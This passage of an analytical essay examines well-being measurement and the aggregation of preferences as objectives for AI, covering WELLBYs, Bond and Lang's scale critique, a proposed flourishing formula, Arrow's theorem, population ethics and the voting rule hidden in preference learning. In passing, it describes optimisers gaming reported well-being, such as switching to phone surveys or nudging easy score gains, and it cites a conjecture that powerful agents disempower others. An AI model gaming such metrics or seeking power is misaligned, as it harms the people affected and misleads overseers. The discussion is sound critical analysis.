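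National *dashboards* add measures of objective conditions to what people report about themselves. UK statisticians publish 59 measures every year and seven headline measures every quarter, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026). Recent figures are mixed. Dagens' *Life satisfaction in Britain fails to rebound after Covid shock*, a news article on the official figures, reports that 26.7% of adults had very high life satisfaction in July to September 2025, up from 25.5% a year earlier. Another 5.1% had very low satisfaction, a share that has stayed near 5% since falling from its peak in 2021. The share in good or very good health fell from 76% at the end of 2020 to 70.9% at the end of 2025. A dashboard doesn't rank its measures, so whether British lives are improving depends on which ones a reader considers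 most important.

Most dashboards also measure only the well-being of a country's current residents. IISD's *UNECE Issues Guidelines to Measure Well-being Beyond GDP* describes United Nations guidelines with ten dimensions, from housing to social connections, for people living "here and now". The guidelines also acknowledge well-being "elsewhere" and "later", since a country can improve its own figures in ways that harm foreigners or future generations. If an AI system's only objective were to improve the national dashboard, that objective would omit the well-being of both groups.

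Officials often want a single unit for comparing projects. One such unit is the *WELLBY* (well-being-adjusted life year), a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on the 0-to-10 scale, for one year. A background paper for HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* recommends valuing it at £13,000, the middle of a range. The low end is based on the value British officials already gave to a year of healthy life, and the high end on research into what people would pay for more life satisfaction. The conversion is linear, so a step from 2 to 3 is worth as much money as a step from 8 to 9.

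Suppose the city's street plan speeds up traffic on the ring road and raises the well-being of 20,000 drivers by 0.05 points each for a year. That comes to 1,000 WELLBYs, or £13 million. Fifty people without cars lose two points each, which comes to 100 WELLBYs, or £1.3 million, so the plan passes easily. (Whether the drivers' gains can make up for the others' losses is a question about combining people's well-being.) But the £13 million depends on a gain that two surveys of 5,000 drivers, one before the change and one after, could not reliably detect. Individual answers typically have a standard deviation of around two points, so the comparison has a margin of error of about 0.08 points, and the true gain could easily be zero. The losses are large enough to detect, but only if somebody surveys those fifty people.

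British guidance does not let such a sum settle the matter. HM Treasury published a new edition of its general manual for comparing projects, *The Green Book (2026)*, in February 2026. Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, telling Parliament in June that the new edition reaffirms the importance of considering well-being. According to London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*, no single headline metric determines value for money, and decision makers should also consider unpriced effects and who bears them. A minister can therefore keep the bus despite the £11.7 million net benefit of cutting it, whereas an AI system whose objective was to maximise WELLBYs would cut it.

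### Faults in the answers

Averaging life-satisfaction scores assumes that the steps on the scale are equal. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang challenged this assumption in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). Someone who answers 8 is more satisfied than when she answers 7, but the scores don't show by how much. Suppose everybody in Ashford answers 7, while half of Burford answers 5 and the other half 8. Ashford has the higher average, 7 against 6.5. If the step from 7 to 8 is instead worth five units, and the other steps are still worth one, then the answers 5, 7 and 8 become 5, 7 and 12. Their order is unchanged, but Burford now has the higher average, 8.5 against 7.

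Bond and Lang showed that this problem is very general. If happiness follows a bell curve in each of two groups, and one curve is even slightly wider, there is always a way to stretch the scale that reverses which group has the higher average. They reversed well-known results from nine areas of happiness research using transformations they considered plausible. A comparison is safer if one group has the larger share of people at or above every point on the scale, because re-spacing the answers then can't change which group has the higher average. Real groups seldom differ this consistently, and even people who give the same answer may not be equally happy.

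Defenders of the scale reply that a reversal can be possible without being likely. Burford overtakes Ashford only if the step from 7 to 8 is worth more than the two steps from 5 to 7 together. The OECD guidance recommends numbers over verbal labels partly because numbers encourage people to treat the steps as equal. Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald (2022) also followed tens of thousands of people in three countries over several decades, and found that those who gave lower scores were more likely to later leave their job, partner or neighbourhood. The relationship was close to a straight line, whereas we would expect a less regular pattern if people used the scale very unevenly.

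The reply makes the extreme transformations less believable, but it does not show that the steps on the scale are equal. The chance of leaving a job may also rise unevenly with unhappiness, which could cancel out uneven steps on the scale. This probably matters little for research on large differences, such as those between the employed and the unemployed. It matters more for an optimiser that raises scores wherever that is easiest. If many people are undecided between 9 and 10 and a small nudge would make them answer 10, the optimiser will nudge them and do nothing for the people at 2.

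People also adapt to what happens to them. In 1978 Philip Brickman and colleagues compared 22 winners of the Illinois lottery with people who had not won, and found no significant difference in how happy they were. People paralysed in accidents were less happy than the comparison group, though still above the middle of the scale. The study was small, and later research found that adaptation varies a lot from one event to another. It is harder still to tell what a recovery means. Three years after losing her bus, the woman may be back at 7 because she has made new friends nearby, or because she has stopped expecting to see her sister and now calls a 7 what she would once have called a 5. The survey records the same number whether she has really recovered or has only adapted her desires.

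Comparisons between cultures have a similar fault. In the first results of the Global Flourishing Study, Indonesia scored highest and Japan lowest. The gap may reflect both how people live and a reluctance among Japanese respondents to rate themselves highly. The OECD recommends verbal labels only at the ends of the scale, because phrases like "somewhat satisfied" are difficult to translate consistently. It has also added experimental questions about balance and harmony, ties to future generations, and connection to nature, which matter more than individual achievement in some cultures.

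Survey results depend partly on how people are interviewed. People report higher well-being over the phone than face to face, and several studies find lower scores online, though the differences may be small. A statistics office that moved its survey from the phone to the web could therefore record a decline even if well-being had not changed. An AI system rewarded for raising average reported well-being could recommend phone interviews, which would raise the score without improving people's lives.

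The last fault is a mismatch in timing. *Positive AI* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody expects life satisfaction to change much from one week to the next, while recommendation algorithms adjust far faster. A video service can measure within minutes whether a viewer started another episode. It can't measure so quickly whether a year of late nights made her life worse, and by the time it could, a new job or a child may also have affected her life. The algorithm therefore learns from the faster signal, which reflects momentary pleasure. The paper describes the same mismatch in management, where a company may disband a well-being team because the benefits did not appear within a few quarterly reports.

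Companies could try to replace slow surveys with fast behavioural data, but research on how well behaviour predicts people's own reports is limited and inconclusive, according to van der Maden and colleagues. They suggest using interviews to link the two. For example, a viewer can tell an interviewer this month that she regrets her viewing habits, long before her life satisfaction changes.

### A formula for flourishing

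Ruan and colleagues, of Harvard's Human Flourishing Program and the advisory firm WTW, have proposed the most explicit recent formula for making well-being an aim of AI. They argue that most companies adopting AI can't wait for long surveys, and they suggest combining survey answers with existing records, such as those on sickness absence, volunteering and air quality. These records can be hard to interpret. A rise in the use of mental-health services, for instance, can mean that more people are ill or that more of the ill are getting help.

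Their measure has six dimensions: physical (PW), emotional (EW), financial (FW), relational (RW), spiritual (SW) and planetary well-being (PLW). Spiritual well-being covers meaning, purpose and hope, with or without religion. Planetary well-being is the capacity of ecosystems to sustain life, human and otherwise. Total flourishing *F* is a weighted sum:

F = ω₁PW + ω₂EW + ω₃FW + ω₄RW + ω₅SW + ω₆PLW

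The weights ω add up to 1 and represent what a society cares about most. *Return on flourishing* is then the change in *F* divided by the resources *C* that somebody spent to bring it about:

RoF = (Fₜ₊₁ − Fₜ) / C

This resembles a financial return on investment and has some of the same weaknesses. A programme that raises *F* by 0.2 for £1 million has a higher return than one that raises it by 0.5 for £5 million, even if the city can afford the second and would be better off with it. The formula also compares *F* before and after a system is introduced, so a system introduced just as a recession ended would get credit for the recovery. Ruan and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that the comparison should be with what would have happened otherwise. That is the right standard, but it requires a comparison group as well as two readings of *F*.

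Finally, they suggest changing what AI systems optimise. In place of profit, engagement or output alone, written Π, a system would maximise

R = αΠ + βF

with α and β as weights. As AI makes goods abundant, they expect β to approach 1 and flourishing to become the dominant aim, which requires α to shrink at the same time. Until then, a lot depends on who picks the weights. Take a design that scores 9 for profit and 5 for flourishing, and another that scores 6 and 7. With equal weights of 0.5 the first wins by 7 to 6.5. With 0.3 on profit and 0.7 on flourishing, the second wins by 6.7 to 6.2. A company can therefore adopt the formula in full and go on choosing exactly the designs it would have chosen anyway.

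More seriously, the weighted sum can hide a severe loss. The table compares three lives, each scored on three dimensions with equal weights. The *geometric mean* multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, so a very low score lowers it much more than it lowers the ordinary average.

| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 9, 1 | 6.33 | 4.33 |
| 6, 6, 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
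| 9, 9, 3 | 7.00 | 6.24 |

If the dimensions are health, money and relationships, the first row is a rich, healthy person with almost nobody in her life. The weighted sum ranks her above the person who is doing fairly well at everything, while the geometric mean ranks her well below. But the geometric mean only penalizes a low score more heavily. If she had a 3 for relationships instead of a 1, both measures would rank her above the other person.

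The geometric mean also depends on where the scale starts. On a scale from 0 to 10, a life with scores of 9, 9 and 2.5 has a geometric mean of 5.87, which is lower than the 6 of a life with scores of 6, 6 and 6. If the survey had numbered the same answers from 1 to 11, every score would be one higher, and the first life would rank above the second, by 7.05 to 7. Bond and Lang's complaint applies here too, because the ranking depends on a choice of numbers that no fact about people's feelings settles.

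A weighted sum can hide lopsided results, and it also rewards an optimiser for producing them. Suppose each of the six weights is one sixth, and £1 million raises a town's financial score by 0.2 or its relational score by 0.1. The system spends every pound on finances for as long as those rates hold. If closing a community centre saves £1 million and lowers the relational score by 0.1, the system closes it and spends the money on finances, because this raises *F* by about 0.017. The damage occurs even though the formula includes relationships. It comes from the rate at which financial gains offset relational losses, as it did with the restaurant agent in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*.

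Ruan and colleagues would normally approve an AI project only if it meets five conditions. Its return on flourishing must be positive. No important dimension of flourishing may fall below a threshold agreed beforehand, and no group may suffer an unacceptable loss. The result must hold up under other reasonable weights and measures, and the project must do at least as well as the feasible alternatives.

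They illustrate the conditions with an imaginary company that uses generative AI to redesign 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers report less autonomy, less financial security and less meaning in their work. In an ordinary business case, this would count as a success. Under the five conditions, the company would have to change the design, for example by guaranteeing retraining or letting workers help plan the new workflow, and then measure the effects again.

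The conditions work well as a check on proposals drawn up by people, but they would offer less protection if a system searched for the plan with the highest *F* subject to the thresholds. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, omitted attributes end up at their minimum values. A dimension that takes more resources to improve than the others would likewise tend to end up just above its threshold, where the conditions no longer protect it. The OECD warns statisticians about a milder version of this problem. A threshold imposes an artificial cutoff, and statisticians who track only whether it is crossed can miss large changes on either side.

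Ruan and colleagues have not calibrated the framework's weights or tried it in the field, and they propose it as an aid to decisions, "not as a ready-made universal reward function." That is hard to reconcile with their proposal to embed flourishing directly in AI objective functions. They ask for pilots before anyone uses the framework where the stakes are high. But even successful pilots would only test *F* with managers consulting it, so they would not show how it behaves when a powerful system tries to increase it.

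### Whether to measure at all

The main argument for organisations measuring their effect on people's lives is that they will otherwise measure and improve something else, usually clicks or revenue. In 2020 IEEE, a professional body for engineers, published a standard for measuring effects on well-being. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who helped to write the standard, argue in *IEEE 7010* that data can replace the assumption that a system's effects are either harmless or unavoidable.

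The standard covers twelve domains: affect, community, culture, education, economy, environment, human settlements, health, government, mental well-being, satisfaction with life, and work. It sets out five activities, which the engineers could apply to the city's street plan. They would first ask who the plan might affect, and interview residents as well as drivers. They would then choose indicators from the twelve domains, preferably ones that researchers have already validated. Next they would collect data before the change and at intervals afterwards, both in the city and in a similar population elsewhere. They would use the results to improve the system, then repeat the process. The interviews are the city's best chance of learning about the woman's bus, because no standard indicator covers it.

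Adoption of the standard is voluntary. It is a "recommended practice", which is weaker than a full standard in IEEE's system, and in 2020 Schiff and colleagues reported no examples of its use. Van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert (2024) add in *Developing and evaluating a design method for positive artificial intelligence* that it does not directly guide designers from a finding to a change in the product, so a team may learn that its users are lonelier but not what to do about it. They developed their own method to fill this gap. Experts rated the designs that novices produced with it as moderately good, but they were judging how plausible the benefits were, not whether anyone's life had improved.

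Van der Maden and colleagues support measuring well-being, but they consider it impossible and ill-advised to reduce it to a single metric, and would use several dimensions to guide decisions. Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) object more radically in *Meaning Is Not A Metric*. They expect every metric to fail eventually as a proxy, and argue that adding more metrics or better ones won't capture what people find meaningful.

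Their argument starts from a distinction that the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made famous. A *thin* description records behaviour without its context, while a *thick* description also explains what the behaviour means to the people involved. The classic example is the Kula ring of the Trobriand Islands, whose inhabitants crossed dangerous seas in small boats to exchange necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A table of the trades would make them look pointless because it would omit that the objects were marks of achievement and standing, much as a championship trophy is valued for the victory it represents.

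Large institutions prefer thin descriptions because they have to treat millions of cases alike. Kommers and colleagues, borrowing a term from the political scientist James C. Scott, say that standard measures make some facts *legible* to the institution and others illegible. A music service can count how often somebody plays a song, but the count doesn't show whether she plays it at parties or in memory of her father. Standardisation lets an institution compare people, but it also removes the context that gives their actions meaning. Adding more variables helps only up to a point, because the relevant context differs from case to case and nobody can list it all in advance.

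They also distinguish what a person finds meaningful from how much meaning she finds. A survey can establish that the woman's sense that her life is worthwhile fell from 8 to 6, but not that she lost the Sundays when she and her sister cooked together from their mother's recipes. A planner who knows only the score might offer her a place at a local lunch club, while one who knows about the Sundays would look for a way to get her there.

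Until recently, thick description needed a trained human observer for every case. Kommers and colleagues propose that large language models do part of this work. Social scientists already use *qualitative coding*, in which they describe in detail what to look for in a text and then score each text, for instance from 0 to 3. A model could write a coding scheme for each new situation and apply it to thousands of accounts, while human experts check a sample. Kommers and colleagues present this as a direction for research and have not shown that it works.

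They take several objections seriously. The models might impose one culture's idea of meaning on everyone, and fluent prose could make this harder to notice than a crude number would. If the method worked, a government could use it to watch what its citizens think. Powerful institutions might also ignore the descriptions, since nothing obliges them to care about what people find meaningful.

The two sides disagree more about what evidence is for than about the evidence itself. Nobody can read 100,000 life stories before choosing a bus route, so a city needs figures to find out which neighbourhoods are doing badly. Descriptions better explain what is wrong there and what would fix it. A person making the decision can use both, but an optimiser in the usual sense needs a score. Qualitative coding supplies one by turning each account back into a number from 0 to 3. If the city's system received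 only those numbers, its data would include the 3 for the woman's loss but not the fact that a Sunday minibus would be enough.

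## Combining the well-being of many people

Cutting the bus produces a large net benefit in WELLBYs because the calculation adds up everybody's gains and losses. Adding is one *social welfare function*, a rule that turns the well-being of many individuals into one ranking of outcomes for society. Other rules can rank the same outcomes differently, even when everyone agrees on how well off each person would be.

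### How the rule decides the outcome

Suppose a town must choose between three policies, P, Q and R, that give three residents these levels of well-being:

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Cara | Total | Worst-off person | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 | 1 | 7.32 |
| Q | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 7.35 |
| R | 9 | 7 | 4 | 20 | 4 | 7.65 |

Utilitarians maximise the total, so they choose P. The philosopher John Rawls argued for making the worst-off as well off as possible, which favours Q. Adding the square roots of each person's points favours R. Under this rule, an extra point counts for more when a person has fewer points, so raising Cara from 1 to 4 is worth as much as raising Ana from 4 to 9. Philosophers who give extra weight to the badly off in this way are called *prioritarians*.

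Maximising the total leaves Cara at 1 to gain a single point overall. The worst-off rule would reject P even if P gave Ana and Ben a thousand points each. Using square roots avoids both extremes, but the facts about the three residents don't show that the square root is the right curve. A rule that minimises the sum of 1 ÷ well-being gives even more priority to people with little well-being, and it ranks Q narrowly above R.

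The rules can also surprise the people who adopt them. Suppose the city's drivers are at 7 and the fifty people who need the bus are at 6, and cutting the bus would lower those fifty to 4. The square-root rule still favors cutting it, because 20,000 tiny gains outweigh fifty large losses. The worst-off rule may not save the bus either. If someone else in the city is already at 2 and never takes the bus, the lowest score is 2 with or without it, so the rule favors neither choice.

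### Arrow's theorem

These rules need to know how well off each person is. Elections collect only rankings, and in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that rankings are not enough. With at least two people and three options, no method of combining them can meet all of the following conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets them out:

- It works for any rankings that people might have.
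- It always produces a ranking for society, never a circle.
- If everybody prefers A to B, society ranks A above B.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- Society's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two. Arrow called this the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

Majority voting on pairs of options breaks the second condition. If three people rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever option society picks, a majority prefers another.

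Other methods avoid circles by giving up independence, and they often disagree with each other. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The *Borda count* gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. A third method, ranked pairs, drops the narrowest majority from the circle and elects B. The Borda count also violates independence, because where people placed C puts B above A even though more voters prefer A to B than the reverse.

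Arrow's theorem does not apply to the three rules in the table of policies, because they use more information than rankings. From rankings alone, a planner would learn that Cara puts P last, but not whether she would lose five points under it or a tenth of a point. A planner who knows everyone's level of well-being can add the levels. This method treats everyone alike and never produces a cyclic ranking, and its comparison of P with R does not depend on Q.

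Adding people's points together assumes that a point for Cara is worth the same as a point for Ana. Arrow rejected this assumption, writing that it "seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. The assumption can decide the result. If each of Cara's points stands for three times as much well-being as one of Ana's or Ben's, the totals become 23 for P, 30 for Q and 28 for R, so Q wins instead of P. Surveys can't show whether the points are equal, because people who give the same answer may differ in well-being. But it is also hard to accept that well-being can never be compared between people, since almost everyone would agree that a person who loses a leg loses more than a person who loses an umbrella. Rough comparisons like this are good enough when the stakes are very unequal, but not for choosing between totals of 21 and 20.

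### Harsanyi's argument for adding

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi offered a proof that society should add up people's well-being, based on assumptions about how people and societies ought to treat risk. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it for a fixed population and a set of gambles over outcomes. The proof assumes that the ranking of gambles by how good they are for each person, and the ranking by how good they are for society, both obey expected utility theory. This means that outcomes can be given numbers so that a gamble's value is the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities. The proof also assumes that if a gamble is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, it is better overall. It follows that society must rank gambles by the sum of the individuals' numbers, with each person's numbers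 suitably rescaled.

Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that these numbers describe attitudes to gambles and may not measure well-being. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that the philosopher John Broome calls this "the standard objection". Suppose a certain well-being of 4 is exactly as good for Cara as a coin toss between 0 and 16. The coin toss averages 8 points of well-being, so 0, 4 and 16 can't be the values of these outcomes on Harsanyi's scale. The values could be their square roots, 0, 2 and 4. If gambles work this way for everyone, and everyone's scale counts equally, Harsanyi's sum is the sum of square roots and selects R. His theorem then supports prioritarianism instead of the utilitarian total it seemed to justify.

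Greaves replies that nobody had a precise scale of well-being before decision theory supplied one. Earlier utilitarians could say that one life was better than another, but they had no definite meaning for "twice as good", so Harsanyi was free to define it with gambles. On this view the dispute is about the meaning of a word. That may justify calling Harsanyi a utilitarian, but a designer still has to decide how much Cara's gains count against Ana's. The theorem doesn't determine this, because anyone can stretch a person's scale without changing how it ranks gambles.

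Peter Diamond challenged the conditions in 1967. If two patients have an equal claim to one dose of medicine, adding up well-being ranks a coin toss no higher than giving the dose to one of them outright, although the toss seems fairer. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* observes that the theorem also applies only when probabilities are objective or agreed. People often disagree, however, about what a policy will do.

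### When policies change who exists

Housing, health and climate policies affect how many people are born, and adding up well-being can then rank a larger population above a smaller one whose members are much better off. A million people at level 10 have a total of 10 million. Two hundred million people at level 0.1, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 20 million, so the second population ranks higher. Derek Parfit called this the *repugnant conclusion* in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

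Maximising average well-being avoids this problem but leads to a worse one. If a hundred people are at level 9, adding a hundred more with decent lives at level 5 lowers the average to 7, while adding one person in agony at −50 lowers it only to about 8.4. By this standard, creating the person in agony is better than creating the hundred people with decent lives.

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no cleverer formula can avoid every conclusion of this kind. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, reports several of his results, and the simplest works like this:

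1. Start with 1,000 people at level 90. Raise them to 91 and add a vast number of people at level 1. The result is no worse, since the first group gains and the newcomers have lives worth living.
2. Level everyone to 2. If the added group is large enough, a preference for equality makes this at least as good.
3. Raise everyone to 3. This is better, because every single person gains.
4. Lives at level 3 are barely worth living, and anyone who rejects the repugnant conclusion will hold that some very happy population is at least as good as any number of such lives. Let the original 1,000 be that population.

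Together, these steps imply that the last population is better than the first and that the first is at least as good as the last, which is a contradiction. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but any complete and consistent ranking of populations must reject at least one of them. Better data on well-being would not help, because the example specifies everyone's well-being exactly.

### Whether a powerful AI should have one fixed utility function

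Eckersley concluded that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not have an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes. He also doubted that learning the objective from people would help, because people's own choices reflect the same conflicting principles. Alternatives include a *partial order*, which leaves some pairs undecided, and a set of probabilities, such as a 70% chance that A is better than B.

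He proved that a minimum amount of indecision is necessary. In the four-step cycle, a partial order has to leave at least two comparisons open, because if only one were open, the other three would determine it by transitivity. With probabilities, a cycle of *n* steps always contains at least one principle that the system has at least a 1/*n* chance of violating. For four steps, that is 25%.

The theorems show that any complete ranking of populations will conflict with some strong intuition, but that doesn't mean an AI would do better without a complete ranking. An AI that leaves some comparisons undecided also fails to satisfy all the principles, and it still has to act when a hospital has one bed and two patients. Eckersley suggests that it could wait, ask a person, choose at random or look for a better option, but he concedes that none of these is ideal.

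Assigning probabilities to ethical theories may not remove the fixed ranking either. If a system is 70% confident in one theory and 30% in another, and maximises the average of their scores weighted by that confidence, it again has a complete ranking, which stays fixed until its confidence changes. The protection comes from a different rule that Eckersley mentions, under which the system acts only when one option is clearly more likely to be best and otherwise asks for supervision. A designer could give that rule to a system with a fixed utility function too.

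Harsanyi's theorem seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that an AI that combines people's preferences in any way other than a sum can make a choice that is bad for everybody. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more.) But this argument assumes that the AI obeys expected utility theory, which requires the complete ranking that Eckersley gives up. An AI could instead rank one option above another only when the first is better for everyone, and leave all other pairs unranked. If it never chose an option ranked below another, it would avoid the essay's objection, but it would be nearly useless, since almost every policy makes somebody worse off.

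Eckersley also conjectured that powerful agents will try to disempower others if their objectives are certain and open-ended, but will mostly leave others alone if their objectives are uncertain. He did not prove either claim, and the second is doubtful because an agent unsure which of several goals to pursue may still seek money and computing power, which would help with all of them.

A weaker argument against giving a powerful system one fixed ranking does succeed. People disagree deeply about which step of the cycle to reject, so whoever gives the system its ranking imposes a contested answer on everyone else. This argument is political and does not follow from the mathematics alone.

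### The voting rule inside preference learning

Developers of language models already combine many people's judgements, usually without choosing a rule for doing so. Preference learning fits a single set of scores to everybody's choices. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when people disagree, these scores rank answers by their Borda count, which here is the average share of comparisons that an answer wins. This happens because fitting adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted share of wins matches its actual share. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs of answers drawn evenly, and a score for each answer that can vary freely.

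The share of comparisons an option wins doesn't measure how much anyone cares. Suppose a change would benefit 60 people by one point each and harm 40 people by five points each. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the change wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher score, even though its total effect on well-being is 60 − 200 = −140 points.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poor students pay for college. Training on customers' choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less often. The majority gains slightly, and some poorer students never find out how they could afford to go. A different training method can't fully solve this, because no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone.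 Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that counting how strongly people feel gives more influence to people with extreme views.

The Borda count has another weakness that matters for chatbots: adding a near-copy of a losing answer can make that answer win. If 60 raters prefer answer X to answer Y and 40 prefer Y, X wins. But the result changes if the raters also rank a paraphrase of Y that everyone finds slightly worse than Y. With two points for each first place and one for each second, X gets 120 points from 60 first places, but Y wins with 140, from 40 first places and 60 second places. Language models often produce near-duplicates, so the winner can depend on how many versions of an answer are in the sample. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair that gives less weight to answers in crowded regions, though someone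 has to define when two answers count as close.

They also report that real reward models can do worse than Borda. A real model can't score each answer independently, because the same parameters produce all the scores. It can therefore rank one answer below another even when every rater preferred the first. Such complete agreement is rare in practice, but when it occurs, every standard voting rule ranks the preferred answer higher.

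Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much well-being such training can lose. Their measure, *distortion*, is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could have given people to the average utility the trained model gives them. With a distortion of 5, people could end up with a fifth of the average utility that was possible. The result depends on β, which measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. At β = 5, someone choosing between the best possible answer and the worst picks the best 99.3% of the time.

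If each person makes only one comparison, every training method has a distortion of at least about β/2 for some population. When β is large, the worst case for standard RLHF is at least about β, twice that minimum. In practice, developers also keep the trained model close to the original one. Under that restriction, RLHF's worst case grows exponentially with β, and it can be unlimited if the two answers in each pair are not drawn independently. *Nash learning from human feedback*, which trains a model to produce answers that are preferred at least half the time over those of any rival model, stays at about β/2 in all these cases.

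The bounds get worse as people choose more reliably, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so their mistakes help show how much they stand to gain or lose. Suppose the 60 people who would gain one point vote for a change only 73% of the time, while the 40 who would lose five points vote against it 99% of the time. The change then gets about 44% of the votes, and training correctly favors the status quo. If everyone voted with perfect reliability, the change would get 60% of the votes and training would wrongly favor it.

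These are worst cases over all possible populations, so they don't show how much a particular chatbot's users lose, but they do show that collecting more answers of the same kind won't remove the problem. Asking different questions might remove it. According to Halpern and colleagues, designers can't use one comparison per person to tell a population that doesn't care from one split evenly between strong opposing views. With two comparisons from each person, they can do so under fairly mild assumptions, and could then optimise whichever social welfare function they chose. The time a person takes to answer may also indicate how strongly she feels.

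### Making the rule explicit

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose openly who gives feedback, what form it takes, and what rule is used to combine it. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks several answers to the same question, and developers combine the rankings with a stated social welfare function and train the reward model on the result. In another, a model learns to predict how people with different characteristics would rate an answer, and developers use it to simulate the ratings of a representative population, which they then combine. The second method could include people who never rated anything, if the predictions about them are accurate.

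With an explicit rule, developers can also check whether people can gain by lying. Suppose three people rate an answer, and their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6. The average is 5. By reporting 0 instead of 3, the first person can pull it down to 4, closer to what she wants. If developers use the median instead, the result stays at 6 whether or not she lies. But the median also ignores how far below the others her honest rating was, so developers who use it to protect against lying lose information about how strongly people feel.

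Much of the work from 2026 aims to turn such proposals into training methods. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, maximising social welfare becomes a linear optimisation problem, which computers can solve easily. The method can also handle goals other than maximising total welfare. The paper illustrates the consequences with real preferences about kidney allocation, food charity, chatbot answers and trolley problems. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes current training as a social choice rule hidden in the loss function, the formula for error that training minimises. Britain's Advanced Research + Invention Agency is funding a project on combining people's safety preferences for AI, and that project supported *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026).

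None of this work removes the need to choose between P, Q and R. If a developer states the rule, other people can see that choice and object to it.

### Why societies manage anyway

Governments have kept making collective decisions, such as passing budgets and building roads, in the 75 years that Arrow's theorem has been known. Some political theorists have concluded from it that the will of the people is an illusion. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, think that nobody should demand all of Arrow's conditions and that the theorem puts no important limit on real decisions.

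The critics have a strong case against the first condition, which requires a method to work for any set of rankings. Real disagreements often have more structure. If residents are arguing about a speed limit, and each likes a limit less the further it is from her favourite, majority voting can't produce a cycle, and the median favourite beats every alternative. Societies also avoid the hardest cases in population ethics, because no parliament has to rank all possible populations.

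This reply rebuts the claim that collective decisions are impossible. It is less reassuring about an AI that applies one rule to everything, because societies get tolerable results partly by not relying on a single rule. Voters can remove a government if the rule it follows starts to hurt them, and courts protect some interests from majorities. An optimiser with a fixed rule lacks such checks unless they are built in, and it searches for extreme outcomes, where different rules give the most different answers.

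Societies also look for new options when the existing ones divide people. Suppose a minibus for the fifty people who lost their bus would cost £100,000 a year and restore the £1.3 million worth of well-being they lost. The city could cut the bus and pay for the minibus out of the drivers' gains. Well-being would then be higher whether measured by the total or by the sum of square roots.

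## What current AI models know about human well-being

The city will think of paying for a minibus only if somebody knows what the lost bus meant, and to whom. Its planners might ask an AI model. Whether the model "understands well-being" depends on which of four abilities they need:

- **Defining:** explaining what makes a life go well, for instance why regular visits to a sister matter.
- **Predicting reports:** estimating the score the woman would give her life in a survey.
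- **Predicting effects:** estimating how much residents' well-being would change if the city cut the bus.
- **Weighing:** comparing her loss with the drivers' gains by the same standard, however somebody words the question.

Discussing well-being, knowing what surveys have found about it, and predicting what would change it are different abilities, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. A well-read person can talk sensibly about friendship without knowing how satisfied people in Peru are with their lives, and a pollster who knows that may be unable to forecast the effects of a new bus route. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately, and often on models that companies have since replaced.

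### Talking about a good life

The Flourishing AI Benchmark tests how well models answer questions about living well. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models on 1,229 questions. The questions cover seven dimensions: character, close relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. The first six match the domains of the Global Flourishing Study. Gloo, the technology company that directed the work, added faith with its partners, partly because research had linked church involvement to flourishing.

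More than three quarters of the questions have a correct answer, and many come from exams in subjects such as medicine, philosophy and personal finance. The others ask for advice. AI models playing the part of experts mark the advice against 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is actionable. Models playing experts in other dimensions also mark an answer if they rate it as relevant to their own dimension. For example, a reply about retirement savings that recommends talking to family also gets a mark for relationships. Each dimension's score is the geometric mean of three results: correct answers, advice on that dimension, and advice on other topics that touches on it. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores, so one bad result lowers it sharply.

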